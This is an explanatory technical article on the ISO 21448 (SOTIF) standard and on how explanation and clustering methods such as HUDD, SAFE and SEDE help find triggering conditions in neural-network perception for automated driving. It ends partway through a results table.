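# Explanation methods for finding SOTIF triggering conditions in learned perception

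## What ISO 21448 asks engineers to find

Safety of the intended functionality (SOTIF) is the part of road-vehicle safety that deals with dangerous behaviour in systems where nothing has broken. For example, a driver-assistance system can have sound hardware and run its software as written, yet fail to brake for a pedestrian because its camera cannot handle the lighting. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) published ISO 21448, the SOTIF standard, in June 2022. Developers who follow it must search for the conditions under which their fault-free system becomes dangerous.

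Much of that search now concerns neural networks, because automated driving systems widely use them to recognise pedestrians, vehicles and signs. The rules inside such a network come from training on labelled images rather than from a programmer. Several research groups have therefore proposed finding dangerous conditions by explaining the network, which means working out which parts of an image or which human-readable features its errors depend on.

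UN Regulation No. 157, which covers the type approval of automated lane-keeping systems, requires assessors to be competent in ISO 21448, as Putze, Westhofen and colleagues (2023) point out in *On Quantification for SOTIF Validation of Automated Driving Systems*. German law accepts compliance with the standard as sufficient for a state-of-the-art safety assessment. The 2022 edition is still the published one, but study of a working draft for a revision began on 3 July 2026, according to the project record for ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality*.

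### Safety when nothing is broken

An older standard, ISO 26262, covers functional safety, which means the absence of unreasonable risk from malfunctions of a vehicle's electrical and electronic systems. Engineers working to it consider what happens if a wire breaks, a memory chip fails or a programmer has made a mistake. The analysis assumes that the function would be safe if it worked as intended. ISO 21448, *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022), covers the cases where this assumption fails. A system that relies on sensors and complex algorithms may misperceive its surroundings, or react badly to a small variation in sensor input, without any fault in the sense of ISO 26262. The introduction to ISO 21448 names machine learning as an area where such causes are particularly relevant. *A Review of Testing Object-Based Environment Perception for Safe Automated Driving*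 (2021) notes that a vehicle can meet ISO 26262 perfectly and still cause accidents because its behavioural logic is wrong.

The boundary between the two standards is unclear in places. ISO concedes that the weaknesses covered by ISO 21448 could be read as systematic faults, and justifies the separate document by the separate countermeasures they require. For example, a workshop can replace a broken camera. But if the camera works and the software that processes its images cannot handle backlight, every car of that model has the same weakness, and a diagnostic routine that looks for broken parts will not detect it.

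### The chain from low sun to missing brakes

Suppose a car has a forward camera and a neural network meant to draw a box around every pedestrian in the image. A pedestrian steps off the kerb with the sun a few degrees above the road directly behind them, and the network draws no box. *Deep Learning Safety Concerns in Automated Driving Perception* (Abrecht, Hirsch and colleagues, 2024) describes how ISO 21448 breaks down such an event. A triggering condition activates a functional insufficiency, which leads to an output insufficiency in one element of the system, and this may contribute to hazardous behaviour of the vehicle.

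The triggering condition here is the low sun behind the pedestrian. The standard, as quoted by Putze and colleagues, defines a triggering condition as a specific circumstance in a scenario that sets off a system reaction, which then contributes to hazardous behaviour. The definition also covers foreseeable misuse, which the example doesn't involve. A single word such as "sun" rarely describes the whole condition. Czarnecki and Kuwajima (2023), in *STEAM & MoSAFE*, treat it as a combination of the missed object and whatever else contributed to the miss, such as bad weather or an unusual appearance. The full condition in the example might therefore be a pedestrian of a certain size in the image, in front of a sun at a certain height, seen through a camera with a certain exposure.

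The functional insufficiency is the weakness already in the system before the pedestrian appeared. It can be a performance insufficiency, which is a limit of technical capability, such as the detector's inability to find people who appear as dark outlines against an overexposed background. It can also be an insufficiency of specification, which is a gap in what the developers wrote down. ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2021), the draft that preceded the standard, gives the example of a system that cannot handle uncommon road signs because the specification left them out. In the low-sun case, the developers may not have stated the lowest sun angle at which the function is allowed to be active. Both kinds may be present at once, and they need different fixes.

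The output insufficiency is the missing box, an error of the detector alone. The hazardous behaviour is that of the whole vehicle, which keeps its speed when it should brake. This leads to harm only if the pedestrian is in the car's path and the driver, if there is one, reacts too late.

Putze and colleagues found that ISO 21448 uses "hazardous behaviour" to define both triggering conditions and functional insufficiencies but never defines the term itself, and that inferring a definition from the standard's diagrams produces a circular one. They propose defining hazardous behaviour as behaviour of the functionality that can lead to a hazard, and a hazard as a potential source of harm. The other terms can then be defined starting from harm.

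Missing a pedestrian in one camera image does not by itself make the car dangerous. If sudden glare hides a vehicle for a single frame, downstream object tracking will very likely fill the gap, according to Zhang, Tao and colleagues (2021) in *Finding Critical Scenarios for Automated Driving Systems*. At 50 km/h, with a detector that runs ten times a second, the car travels about 1.4 m during one missed frame. During a two-second miss it travels about 28 m, more than twice the roughly 12 m it needs to stop under hard braking (8 m/s²). Czarnecki and Kuwajima accordingly describe dangerous errors as patterns over time, for example by the total time the detector misses an obstacle during the approach. A method that only counts misclassified images does not capture these patterns.

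In October 2024 the US road-safety agency, NHTSA, opened an investigation of Tesla's driver-assistance system FSD after four crashes in conditions such as sun glare, fog or airborne dust. In one of them, the car killed a pedestrian. The agency had identified nine incidents by March 2026, when it upgraded the investigation. FSD relies on cameras alone, and in *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) NHTSA raises the concern that the system fails to detect when glare or obscured air has degraded the cameras' performance, or to warn the driver in time. The agency does not use the vocabulary of ISO 21448 and was still investigating, but the suspected sequence closely resembles the chain above.

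### Known and unknown, hazardous and not

Developers design a driving system for a certain range of roads, weather, light and traffic, called its operational design domain (ODD). For instance, *Analysis of Functional Insufficiencies and Triggering Conditions to Improve the SOTIF* (Conrad and Schildbach, 2024) limits a trajectory planner to divided German motorways without pedestrians, at temperatures between −20 °C and +50 °C. ISO 21448 sorts the scenarios within an ODD by whether the developers know them and whether they can lead to hazardous behaviour. The table follows the numbering in *A Systematic Literature Review on Safety of the Intended Functionality* (Patel, Jung and Khatun, 2025) and gives examples for the pedestrian detector.

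| Area | Scenario | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Known, not hazardous | A pedestrian crosses at noon; tests show reliable detection |
| 2 | Known, hazardous | A pedestrian crosses in front of a low sun; tests have exposed the misses |
| 3 | Unknown, hazardous | The same crossing, before anyone on the team has thought of it |
| 4 | Unknown, not hazardous | A pedestrian carries a ladder; nobody has considered it, and the detector copes |

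Engineers aim to reduce the risk in Areas 2 and 3. They can reproduce an Area 2 scenario, change the system and test again. Area 3 is much harder because its scenarios are unknown. *Is Scenario Generation Ready for SOTIF?* (2023) counts a scenario as known if it rests on real-world observations, belongs to an existing database or comes from expert design. All other scenarios are unknown, and so is the system's behaviour in them. Engineers therefore cannot tell whether an unknown scenario belongs to Area 3 or Area 4 without testing it, and they cannot test it until a person or method has proposed it.

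### What Clause 7 requires

Developers search for triggering conditions mainly under Clause 7 of the standard. By then they have specified the system (Clause 5), identified its hazards and set acceptance criteria, meaning the level of risk they will tolerate (Clause 6). Under Clause 7, they first analyse the system for potential functional insufficiencies and the conditions that could activate them. They must do this systematically and with expert knowledge, and may add inductive, deductive or exploratory methods. They then evaluate how the system responds in scenarios that contain those conditions. If the risk is too high, they modify the system (Clause 8). Later they test known scenarios (Clause 10), evaluate the risk from unknown ones (Clause 11) and monitor cars in use (Clause 13).

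According to Putze and colleagues, a system passes this stage when the remaining risk of a hazardous event is below the acceptance criteria and no known scenario could lead to unreasonable risk for specific road users. The second condition is easier to meet if the team searches superficially, because it then knows of fewer scenarios. Clause 11 exists partly to catch scenarios the team missed, but it comes late, when changes to a detector cost more.

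The standard gives engineers a lot of freedom in how they search. Putze and colleagues observe that the binding "shall" statements appear only in the short lists of objectives at the head of each clause, and Clause 7 does not require anyone to quantify the risk. Czarnecki and Kuwajima similarly complain that the standard suggests analysing the system's architecture for insufficiencies but offers no concrete method. Explanation methods are one possible way to fill this gap, alongside the expert hazard analysis that engineers already practise. A companion specification, ISO/PAS 8800, deals more specifically with AI in road vehicles.

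The title of Clause 7 refers to "potential" triggering conditions. In the wording that *Safety of the Intended Functionality Concept Integration into a Validation Tool Suite* (2023) reproduces, a condition is "potential" while its ability to initiate a corresponding reaction "is not yet established". "Candidate condition" is a handier term for such a condition, which a person or a method has suggested but no test has yet tied to a higher error rate. Low sun, for example, is a candidate until someone compares the detector's misses with and without it.

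### Three ways for a condition to be unknown

Engineers usually begin with a list of triggering conditions. *Triggering Conditions Analysis and Use Case for Validation of ADAS/ADS Functions* (2023) describes a database organized as a tree. Broad categories such as environmental conditions are at the top, followed by weather and illumination, then rain, snow and fog, and finally light, medium and heavy intensities. Relative to such a list, "unknown" can mean three different things.

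A factor can be missing from the list. Abrecht and colleagues mention electric scooters, which nobody foresaw when many detection datasets were built. A detector would generally mistake the rider for a pedestrian. In the low-sun example, the list includes the height of the sun but not the state of the windscreen, where a film of road salt might scatter the light across the image.

An unlisted combination is made up of factors that are already on the list. Low sun, a wet road that mirrors it and a pedestrian in a pale coat may each be harmless to the detector alone but cause a miss together. Zhang and colleagues, drawing on an annex to the standard's 2019 predecessor, trace unknown critical scenarios to either an unknown factor or an unknown combination of known factors. The number of combinations quickly exceeds what any test programme can cover. Even 20 factors with three levels each give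 60 single settings, 1,710 pairs, 30,780 triples and about 3.5 billion complete combinations.

Finally, a factor can be on the list while its effect on this particular network is unmeasured. Engineers know that low sun troubles cameras, but they can't tell from a list whether it raises this detector's miss rate from 2% to 3% or from 2% to 40%, or how low the sun must be to do so. Under the standard, such a scenario may already count as known because an expert has thought of it, but nobody can yet say whether it belongs in Area 1 or Area 2. Measuring the effect is useful and probably the most frequent kind of work, though it is a smaller achievement than finding the salt on the windscreen. A claim to have discovered "unknown" conditions is therefore hard to assess without knowing which of these meanings is intended.

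### Why a learned detector is harder to search

With a conventional sensor, engineers can often derive a triggering condition from the design. For example, suppose a radar covers 10 degrees to either side of straight ahead. On a bend of radius R, a car at distance d appears at an angle θ to the radar's axis, where sin θ = d / 2R. A car 50 m ahead therefore leaves the radar's view when the bend's radius is less than 50 / (2 sin 10°), or about 144 m. This calculation gives the condition, its threshold and its cause before any road testing. Some radar problems are harder to predict, such as stray reflections from metal barriers, so the difference from learned perception is one of degree.

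For a neural network there is no such line of geometry. Training determines which features the network extracts from an image, and Abrecht and colleagues note that people can neither formally analyse nor interpret most of them. What remains is mostly statistical testing of a black box. Several other properties of these networks make such testing less informative than it sounds:

- Small changes to the input that leave its meaning intact can change the output a great deal. A good result with the sun at eight degrees is weak evidence about six degrees.
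- Two networks can reach the same overall performance and have completely different weaknesses. A list of triggering conditions for one detector may not fit its successor, even if the benchmark score has not moved.
- Developers can describe the operational design domain in words such as "dusk" or "wet road", but not down to the pixels that the network actually processes. Its weaknesses need not follow the boundaries of those words.
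- Average scores hide rare conditions. Suppose low sun occurs in 1% of the test images and the detector misses half the pedestrians there, against 2% elsewhere. If pedestrians are spread evenly over the images, the overall miss rate rises only from 2% to about 2.5%.

Explanation methods address this opacity by examining the network's internals, or at least how its output depends on its input. Two families of these methods are most relevant here.

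Attribution assigns each input, or each unit inside the network, a score for how much it contributed to one particular output. The simplest version takes the derivative of the output f with respect to each pixel value xᵢ. A large ∂f/∂xᵢ means that a small change to this pixel would change the output strongly. Other versions distribute the output score backwards through the layers, or cover parts of the image and record how far the score falls. The scores can be displayed as a heatmap over the image or over a layer of the network. When the network misses a pedestrian, there is no bounding box to explain, so the engineer has to choose another output, such as the network's score for "pedestrian" at the place where the person stands. A heatmap shows where the network's output is sensitive, but doesn't identify what in that area affects it. A bright patch around the pedestrian's head could be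 due to the sun, the shape of a hat or the building behind.

Concept analysis starts from concepts people already use, such as "leg" or "wheel", and looks for their counterparts in the network's internal activations. In a common form, an engineer collects images with and without legs, passes each image x through the network and records the activations at one layer as a list of numbers, a(x). A simple classifier then learns weights w and an offset b such that w·a(x) + b is positive when a leg is visible and negative when none is. If the classifier works on new images, that layer carries information about legs, and the engineer can check whether this information disappears when a pedestrian stands in front of a low sun. The result is already expressed in words, but somebody has to think of the concept and find pictures of it. Some variants first group activations automatically, but somebody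 still has to name the groups. The classifier also shows only that the information is present at that layer, not that the detector uses it.

### Five questions for any method

Under Clause 7, engineers search for potential triggering conditions, and an attractive heatmap or a well-named concept can be useless for that search. How much an explanation method contributes depends on the answers to five questions.

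1. Does the method need errors already observed? A method that sorts known misses can start only once somebody has collected images, labelled them and seen the detector fail. If no image in the set shows a pedestrian against the sun, it has no such miss to sort.

2. Can it go beyond a given list? A search through listed attributes can turn up unlisted combinations and measure unmeasured effects, but the salt on the windscreen will stay hidden unless the method can pick up factors that nobody entered.

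3. Does it yield a description others can use? A test engineer needs something like "sun below ten degrees, within five degrees of the pedestrian's direction" in order to stage the scene, and a safety manager needs it in order to restrict the function. A cluster of forty similar heatmaps does not do this job until somebody has put it into words, and two people may choose different words.

4. Does it show cause? Low sun tends to come with long shadows, winter clothing and evening traffic, and any of these could be responsible for the misses. Czarnecki and Kuwajima make the point with the colour of an obstacle, which always affects the camera image and may or may not explain a particular miss. The straightforward check is to change the suspected condition alone, for example by moving the sun in a simulator while the rest of the scene stays fixed, and to see whether the miss goes away.

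5. Does it say how often the condition occurs and whether the vehicle becomes dangerous? A weakness that shows up once in a million hours of driving, or that tracking always repairs, does not deserve the same effort as one that returns every clear evening in winter.

The last question has a mathematical form. Putze and colleagues bound the probability of a harm H by adding up contributions from every identified combination of a triggering condition T, a hazardous behaviour B and a hazardous event E, which is the moment when the hazard meets a scenario in which it can do harm:

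P(H) ≤ Σ P(T) · P(B | T) · P(E | B, T) · P(H | E, B, T)

In the example, P(T) is the probability of meeting a pedestrian in front of a low sun while the function is in use, which the standard calls occurrence. P(B | T) is the probability that the car then fails to brake, P(E | B, T) that the pedestrian is in its path, and P(H | E, B, T) that injury follows. Explaining a detector can help with only part of the second factor, because whether the car brakes also depends on tracking, other sensors and planning. All four factors depend on the system and on where it drives. For example, a car that avoids town streets meets fewer pedestrians at sunset. As Putze and colleagues state, the bound also rests on the assumption that harm arises only through combinations already identified, so the sum leaves out any triggering condition that nobody has found.

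## Grouping a network's errors by their heatmaps: HUDD

A heatmap explains one output of a network for one image. A network can make thousands of errors on a test set, and an engineer looking for what they have in common would have to compare thousands of heatmaps. HUDD (Heatmap-based Unsupervised Debugging of DNNs, or deep neural networks) automates much of this comparison by sorting the images on which the network failed into clusters with similar heatmaps. The engineer then only needs to look at a few images from each cluster.

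*Supporting DNN Safety Analysis and Retraining through Heatmap-based Unsupervised Learning* (Fahmy, Pastore and colleagues, 2020) is the earliest full proposal to use attribution for this kind of safety analysis. The researchers developed it with IEE, a car supplier whose products include driver-monitoring cameras. IEE has to comply with ISO/PAS 21448, the 2019 predecessor of the SOTIF standard. The researchers use "root causes" to mean characteristics of the input images that lead to errors, such as a closed eye. Such a characteristic is a candidate condition until someone has tested it.

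Fahmy, Pastore and Briand (2022) report in *HUDD* that the 2019 document suggests measuring accuracy to find unsafe scenarios and then inspecting the error images by hand. Both steps can miss rare conditions. For example, the simulator that produced IEE's eye images picks a horizontal head angle between 160 and 220 degrees, so very few images show a head turned fully to either side. One eye is barely visible in those images, but there are too few of them for errors to affect the average accuracy much.

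### From heatmaps to clusters

HUDD computes its heatmaps with layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which distributes the output score backwards, one layer at a time. For a simple layer, unit i receives the relevance

Rᵢ = Σₗ ( aᵢwᵢₗ⁺ / Σₕ aₕwₕₗ⁺ ) · Rₗ

where aᵢ is the activation of unit i, wᵢₗ⁺ is the weight of its connection to unit l in the layer above (negative weights count as zero), and Rₗ is the relevance that unit l has already received. The sum over h runs through all units that feed into l. Suppose unit l has a relevance of 6, and three units with activations 2, 1 and 3 feed into it through weights of 1, 1 and −2. Their contributions are 2, 1 and 0, so they receive relevances of 4, 2 and 0. The total is still 6.

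Repeating this down to the pixels produces a heatmap over the image. HUDD instead uses the heatmaps of internal layers, because these layers discard some irrelevant detail, such as the background. These heatmaps are large. For example, the eighth layer's heatmap has 169 × 256 = 43,264 values in AlexNet, an older image classifier whose design five of the six tested networks follow.

HUDD rescales the values within each layer and calculates the distance between each pair of error images a and b as the square root of Σ(Hₐ − H_b)², summed over all positions in their heatmaps H. With 5,371 errors, there are about 14.4 million pairs per layer. HUDD then groups the images with hierarchical agglomerative clustering, a standard procedure that starts with each image as its own cluster and repeatedly merges the two clusters whose union adds least to the variance within clusters.

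The merging would continue until only one cluster remained, so HUDD needs a stopping point. For each possible number of clusters, it computes the average distance between images in the same cluster, weighted by cluster size. It chooses the number beyond which adding clusters barely reduces this average, so nobody has to specify the number of causes in advance. It repeats the calculation for every layer and keeps the layer with the tightest clusters.

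An engineer then looks at about five images from each cluster, or at an animation of all the images in it. In some clusters for IEE's gaze detector, the pupil is barely visible. In others, the gaze lies close to the border between two directions, such as "top centre" and "top right". One cluster shows eyes looking straight ahead, a direction for which the detector has no class. In ISO 21448 terms, the missing class is an insufficiency of specification, and extra training images will not help until somebody adds the class.

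### What the clusters had in common

Fahmy and colleagues applied HUDD to six networks. Four perform tasks that IEE was developing for the car's interior and process simulated images. The other two process real photographs.

| Task of the network | Images | Accuracy | Errors | Clusters | Share of error images to inspect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaze direction | Simulated | 95.95% | 5,371 | 16 | 1.49% |
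| Open or closed eyes (drowsiness) | Simulated | 88.03% | 506 | 14 | 13.82% |
| Head pose | Simulated | 44.07% | 1,580 | 17 | 5.38% |
| Facial landmarks | Simulated | 44.99% | 1,554 | 71 | 22.84% |
| Eyeglasses | Real | 84.12% | 838 | 14 | 8.35% |
| Traffic signs | Real | 81.65% | 2,317 | 20 | 4.31% |

The last column assumes five images per cluster, so for the gaze detector an engineer would look at 80 images instead of 5,371. The facial-landmark network has more clusters because HUDD processes seven parts of the face separately. Fahmy and colleagues did not time any engineers, so these shares are an estimate of the effort.

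A small number of clusters is only useful if the images in each share something. Simulated images make this easy to check, because the simulator records the head angle, the lighting and other parameters of every image. For each cluster and each parameter, the researchers calculated

reduction in variance = 1 − (variance within the cluster / variance among all error images)

Suppose a cluster contains five images with head angles of 216, 217, 218, 219 and 220 degrees. Their mean is 218 and their variance is 2. If the angles of all error images are spread evenly between 160 and 220 degrees, the overall variance is 60²/12 = 300. The reduction in variance is 1 − 2/300, or about 99%. An engineer would easily notice that all five heads are turned to the same side.

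Every cluster for the gaze and head-pose networks had at least one parameter whose variance fell by half or more. The same was true of 96% of the landmark clusters, but only 57% of the drowsiness clusters. Half is a lenient threshold, since a cluster in the example would pass with a standard deviation of 12 degrees, against 17 degrees for all the errors. A cluster also needs only one such parameter to pass, and the landmark network has 54 parameters and an average of 22 images per cluster, so some of its clusters could pass by chance. The gaze result is more convincing because there are only 13 parameters and more than 300 images per cluster. With a required reduction of 90%, 93% of the gaze clusters still passed, but only 29% of the drowsiness clusters did.

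Similar images do not necessarily explain an error, so for three of the networks the researchers listed "unsafe values" at which they expected errors, such as gaze angles on the border between two classes or a head turned fully to one side. They counted a cluster as explanatory if a parameter such as gaze angle varied little within it and averaged close to an unsafe value. This was true of 13 of 15 gaze clusters (the total is 16 elsewhere in the paper), 8 of 14 drowsiness clusters and 15 of 17 head-pose clusters.

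HUDD passes this test by rediscovering conditions that the researchers had already listed. The clusters that failed are more relevant to finding unknown conditions. In the two failed head-pose clusters, the faces showed white teeth, which stand out in a grey image and never appeared in the training images. Some of the failed drowsiness clusters contained narrow, almond-shaped eyes. The simulator had no parameter for either feature, so a search through its parameters could not have found them. These features are the best evidence in the paper that heatmap clusters can reveal a factor nobody had included in the simulator's parameters. However, the teeth remain a candidate condition, because the researchers did not check whether the errors disappeared when the same faces had closed mouths.

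### How much the clusters add to retraining

HUDD also uses the clusters to choose new training images. It picks the unlabelled images whose heatmaps are closest to the clusters, and engineers label only these. It then duplicates images from the smaller clusters so that rare causes get as much weight as common ones, and retrains the network.

The largest improvement was in the landmark network, whose accuracy rose by 30.24 percentage points, from 44.99% to 75.23%. Most of this gain had little to do with the clusters, since accuracy rose to 73.83% when Fahmy and colleagues labelled the same number of randomly chosen images. HUDD's selection added only 1.4 points. Its lead over the better of two simple baselines ranged from 0.3 points for traffic signs to about 2.1 for drowsiness. The original landmark network was trained on only six simulated faces and the new pool contained two more, which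 probably explains why even randomly chosen images helped so much.

The comparison also slightly favours HUDD, because HUDD selects images that resemble errors in the test set and the researchers then measured accuracy on the same test set. The retraining results are therefore weak evidence that the clusters capture the causes of the errors.

### Similar clusters without heatmaps

HUDD needs access to the network's internals and a version of LRP for each type of layer. A car supplier that buys a finished network may have neither. Some of the same researchers therefore developed SAFE (Safety Analysis based on Feature Extraction), which doesn't use heatmaps.

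*Black-box Safety Analysis and Retraining of DNNs* (Attaoui, Fahmy and colleagues, 2022) describes SAFE, which passes each error image through VGG-16, a separate network already trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. VGG-16 turns the image into 512 numbers that describe its visual features, and a further step reduces these to 256. A clustering algorithm called DBSCAN then finds regions where many images lie close together and leaves out isolated images as noise. SAFE uses the network under test only to identify the error images.

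Although SAFE has less information, it did at least as well as HUDD on the same six networks. Its clusters covered 92% of the unsafe values for gaze (71% for HUDD), 64% for drowsiness (50%) and 80% for head pose (60%). The drowsiness figures mean little, because the values that SAFE missed were gaze angles, which hardly matter for deciding whether an eye is open. SAFE also took only about three minutes and 74 MB of memory to extract features from the gaze images, compared with 65 minutes and almost 79 GB for HUDD's heatmaps.

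SAFE's success raises the question of whether heatmaps are needed. A cluster of similar-looking errors does not strictly explain the network, because the engineer must still infer why it failed. The same is largely true of HUDD, whose users look at the images in a cluster rather than at 43,264 relevance scores.

### Ninety-nine ways to form clusters

HUDD and SAFE differ in several respects, so comparing them cannot show whether the heatmaps or the clustering algorithm caused the difference in their results. *Supporting Safety Analysis of Image-processing DNNs through Clustering-based Approaches* (Attaoui, Fahmy and colleagues, 2023) varies the parts separately in a larger comparison. It combines 11 ways of turning an image into numbers with three options for condensing those numbers and three clustering algorithms, for a total of 99 pipelines. The 11 ways include HUDD's internal heatmaps,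 LRP heatmaps of the input and the features of four pretrained networks.

To create errors with known causes, the researchers took images that a network had classified correctly and altered them until it failed, for instance by darkening or blurring the picture or drawing a mask over the face. This gave 29 combinations of network and cause across six networks. A good pipeline should produce pure clusters, in which nearly all images share one cause. It should also cover every cause. The researchers counted a cause as covered if it accounted for at least 90% of the images in at least one cluster.

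They recommend a relative of SAFE that combines VGG-16 features with DBSCAN and UMAP, which condenses the features while trying to keep similar images close together. Its clusters had an average purity of 94.3% and covered 96.7% of the causes, compared with 63.1% purity and 76.7% coverage for the best pipeline using HUDD's heatmaps. However, a summary table in the same paper lists this heatmap pipeline at 99% purity and 96% coverage on three of the networks, which does not match the detailed results, so the size of the difference between the two pipelines is uncertain.

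Attaoui and colleagues suggest a plausible reason for the poorer result. A heatmap shows which parts of an image influenced the output, but blur, noise and darkness affect the whole image. Two blurred faces, one with a shadow on the mouth and the other with a shadow on the eyes, may have different heatmaps and so end up in different clusters. This would be a serious weakness in a search for triggering conditions, because fog, darkness and a dirty windscreen also affect most of the image.

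However, the choice of causes put heatmaps at a disadvantage. Noise, blur, darkness and wrong scaling, which all change the whole image, account for 24 of the 29 combinations. Some are also doubtful as triggering conditions, because the researchers attribute noise partly to defective cameras and wrong scaling to misconfigured ones, and defective cameras fall under ISO 26262. On the errors that three of the networks made on unaltered images, the two approaches were much closer. The heatmap pipeline had the highest purity of all 99 pipelines, at 92% against 87% for the recommended one, but it covered 91% of the listed causes, while the recommended one covered them all.

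Rare causes were harder for every pipeline. When a cause accounted for less than 18% of the error images, the recommended pipeline's coverage fell from 100% to 85%, and when it accounted for less than 5%, no pipeline did well. An unknown hazardous condition is likely to be this rare, since someone would probably have noticed a common one earlier.

The recommended pipeline also splits causes into many small clusters, producing 174 for the 28 causes it covered, or about six per cause. The researchers estimated a 91% saving in effort, assuming that watching a cluster as an animation takes no longer than viewing one image. An engineer who looked at five images per cluster, as in the earlier papers, would view up to 870 of the 1,990 altered images, or 44%.

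### From a cluster to a triggering condition

More recent work still uses clustering, but mostly without heatmaps. *CAFD* (2026) estimates the number of distinct faults in a neural network by clustering VGG-16 features of the failed inputs. *Unsupervised Discovery of Failure Taxonomies from Deployment Logs* (2025) applies the idea to videos of real car crashes and, without predefined labels, finds categories such as rear-end collisions and failures of perception in poor visibility. People were driving these cars, so the categories describe crashes rather than the weaknesses of a particular network.

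It is still hard to establish whether the images in a cluster fail for the same reason. *Empirical Insights of Test Selection Metrics under Multiple Testing Objectives* (2026) reports that retraining a network on 85% of the inputs in one error cluster made it significantly more accurate on that cluster but not on the others. This suggests that the clusters need different remedies, but it does not identify the feature responsible, and the clusters did not come from HUDD. Explanations in general also call for caution. *XMutant* (2025), which uses them to generate tests, cites a comparison in which methods that explain single inputs and methods that explain the network's behaviour as a whole gave dissimilar explanations of the same failures.

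HUDD and SAFE have a more basic difficulty with identifying causes, because they cluster only the errors. Suppose a cluster contains 300 images of drivers with glasses. If the network handled another 30,000 images of drivers with glasses correctly, its error rate for them is about 1%, which may be lower than its average. An engineer has to compare the error rates with and without the feature before treating it as a triggering condition. Methods that search for weak slices make this comparison as part of the search.

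Someone also has to describe in words what the images in each cluster have in common. Attaoui and colleagues tested this step for SAFE with 19 doctoral students. After seeing five images from a cluster, 89% of the participants identified the correct common feature. With 15 images, 74% did, perhaps because larger samples contain more images that don't fit, although the study was too small to establish a difference. The participants chose their answers from a prepared list, which is easier than finding their own words for a feature such as white teeth or a film of salt on the windscreen. SEDE, a later method from the same group, automates part of this step by describing clusters in terms of simulator parameters.

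HUDD and SAFE can only group errors that are already in the test set. This may be why neither found a cluster for heads tilted fully downwards in the head-pose network's errors. Attaoui and colleagues suspected that such images confuse the clustering, but their later comparison lists no errors near this angle, which would be a simpler explanation. When SAFE selects images for retraining, it leaves out those far from the existing clusters, on the assumption that the test set represents the real world. Those images would be among the first to check in a search for unknown hazardous scenarios.

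Most of the evidence comes from cameras inside the car. Many of the images are cropped to a single face or eye, which Attaoui and colleagues acknowledge may make clustering easier. The 2023 comparison included two networks that process real road images, one for steering and one for locating other cars, but the researchers injected only noise, blur, darkness and wrong scaling into those images. The results therefore provide little evidence about conditions that involve a particular object on the road, such as a pedestrian in front of a low sun.

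## Describing error groups in simulator terms: SEDE

An engineer inspecting a HUDD cluster may notice that every driver's head is turned left but miss that the light always comes from one side. A safety analysis needs the whole condition, with limits that a test engineer can reproduce. SEDE (Simulator-based Explanations for DNN failurEs) recreates the errors in a simulator and derives a rule from the simulator's settings, such as "head turned more than 50 degrees".

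In *Simulator-based explanation and debugging of hazard-triggering events*, Fahmy, Pastore and colleagues (2022) assume that engineers build the network in a common way, training it first on simulated images, which are easy to produce and come with labels. The engineers then fine-tune it on a smaller number of real photographs and test it on others. SEDE explains the errors from this test.

### Recreating a cluster in the simulator

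A simulator cannot take a photograph as input, so SEDE has to search for settings that reproduce what the photographs in a cluster have in common. Its genetic algorithm starts with random settings for parameters such as the head angles and lamp position, then repeatedly combines and alters the better ones.

To score a simulated image i, SEDE passes it through the network, computes its heatmap and calculates

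d(i) = (distance from i to the cluster's central image) / (distance from the central image to the cluster's farthest member)

The value d(i) is an image's distance from the cluster centre divided by the farthest member's distance, with both distances measured between heatmaps. An image with d(i) ≤ 1 counts as a member of the cluster. If the farthest member is 20 units from the centre and a simulated image is 30 units away, d(i) is 1.5, and the algorithm tries to reduce it. Once the images are inside the cluster, the algorithm makes their settings as different from each other as possible. Otherwise the images might all show a face with blue eyes, and the rule could include eye colour by accident.

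SEDE runs three searches for each cluster, with 25 images and 100 rounds in each:

1. It looks for varied images that belong to the cluster, whether or not the network fails on them.
2. For each of these, it looks for a similar image in the cluster on which the network does fail.
3. For each failing image, it looks for the most similar image that the network gets right.

The last search helps locate thresholds. If the network fails with the head at 52 degrees and succeeds at 49, with everything else nearly equal, the boundary must be close to 50. The three searches took an average of 80 hours per cluster with the simpler of two simulators and 400 hours with the more detailed one.

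A rule-learning algorithm called PART then compares the settings of the failing and passing images. It builds part of a decision tree, turns the branch that covers the most images into a rule, and repeats the process on the images that the rule doesn't cover.

### One rule in plain words

Fahmy and colleagues give the following example for a network that recognises head poses:

1. If HeadPose_Y > 50.34, the network fails.
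2. Otherwise, if HeadPose_Y < 13.34, it is correct.
3. Otherwise, if HeadPose_Z > 60 and HeadPose_Y > 30, it fails.
4. Otherwise, if HeadPose_Z ≤ 60, it is correct.
5. Otherwise, it fails.

HeadPose_Y is the angle of the head's turn to the person's left, and HeadPose_Z is its sideways tilt. The list can be simplified to two conditions. The network fails if the head is turned by more than 50.34 degrees, which leaves the left eye barely visible, or if it is turned by at least 13.34 degrees and tilted by more than 60 degrees. Most people can't tilt their head that far, so an engineer would have to check how the simulator measures tilt before using the second condition.

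SEDE also adds a range for each parameter that the learned rules do not mention, based on the lowest and highest values among the failing images. In the example, it adds HeadPose_X > 10, which means the person is looking upwards. The passing images may well share this property, so it is weaker evidence of a cause than the learned constraints. Fahmy, Pastore and colleagues have published all their rules, with the learned constraints in bold.

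A safety analyst could write the head-turning part of the rule as the entry below. The effect on the vehicle is hypothetical, because the researchers tested only the network.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Candidate condition | Driver looks upwards by more than 10° with the head turned more than 50° to the left |
| Functional insufficiency | The network cannot reliably recognise head pose when one eye is barely visible |
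| Output insufficiency | Wrong head-pose class |
| Possible hazardous behaviour | The car does not warn a driver who is looking away from the road |
| Still to be measured | Error rate under this condition, in simulation and on real images; how often drivers hold this pose |

The entry leaves out the decimals in 50.34, which have no practical meaning because PART learned from at most 25 failing and 25 passing images.

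### Testing the rules on new images

With so few images and up to 23 parameters, a rule could easily fit by chance. Fahmy and colleagues therefore generated 500 new images for each rule, with random parameter values within its ranges. They compared the network's accuracy on these images with its accuracy on 500 random images from the simulator's full range.

They did this for three networks developed with IEE. Two classify images of a head into nine poses, and the third locates 27 landmarks on a face. One head-pose network and the landmark network were trained on images from IEE-Faces, a simulator with 13 parameters. The other head-pose network was trained on images from IEE-Humans, which has 23 parameters and produces more realistic images. The table shows error rates calculated from the reported accuracies.

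| Network | Simulator | Rules | Errors on random simulated images | Errors on images from the rules (average and range) | Errors on real test images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Head pose | IEE-Faces | 7 | 13.0% | 50.0% (20.2–93.8%) | 48.4% |
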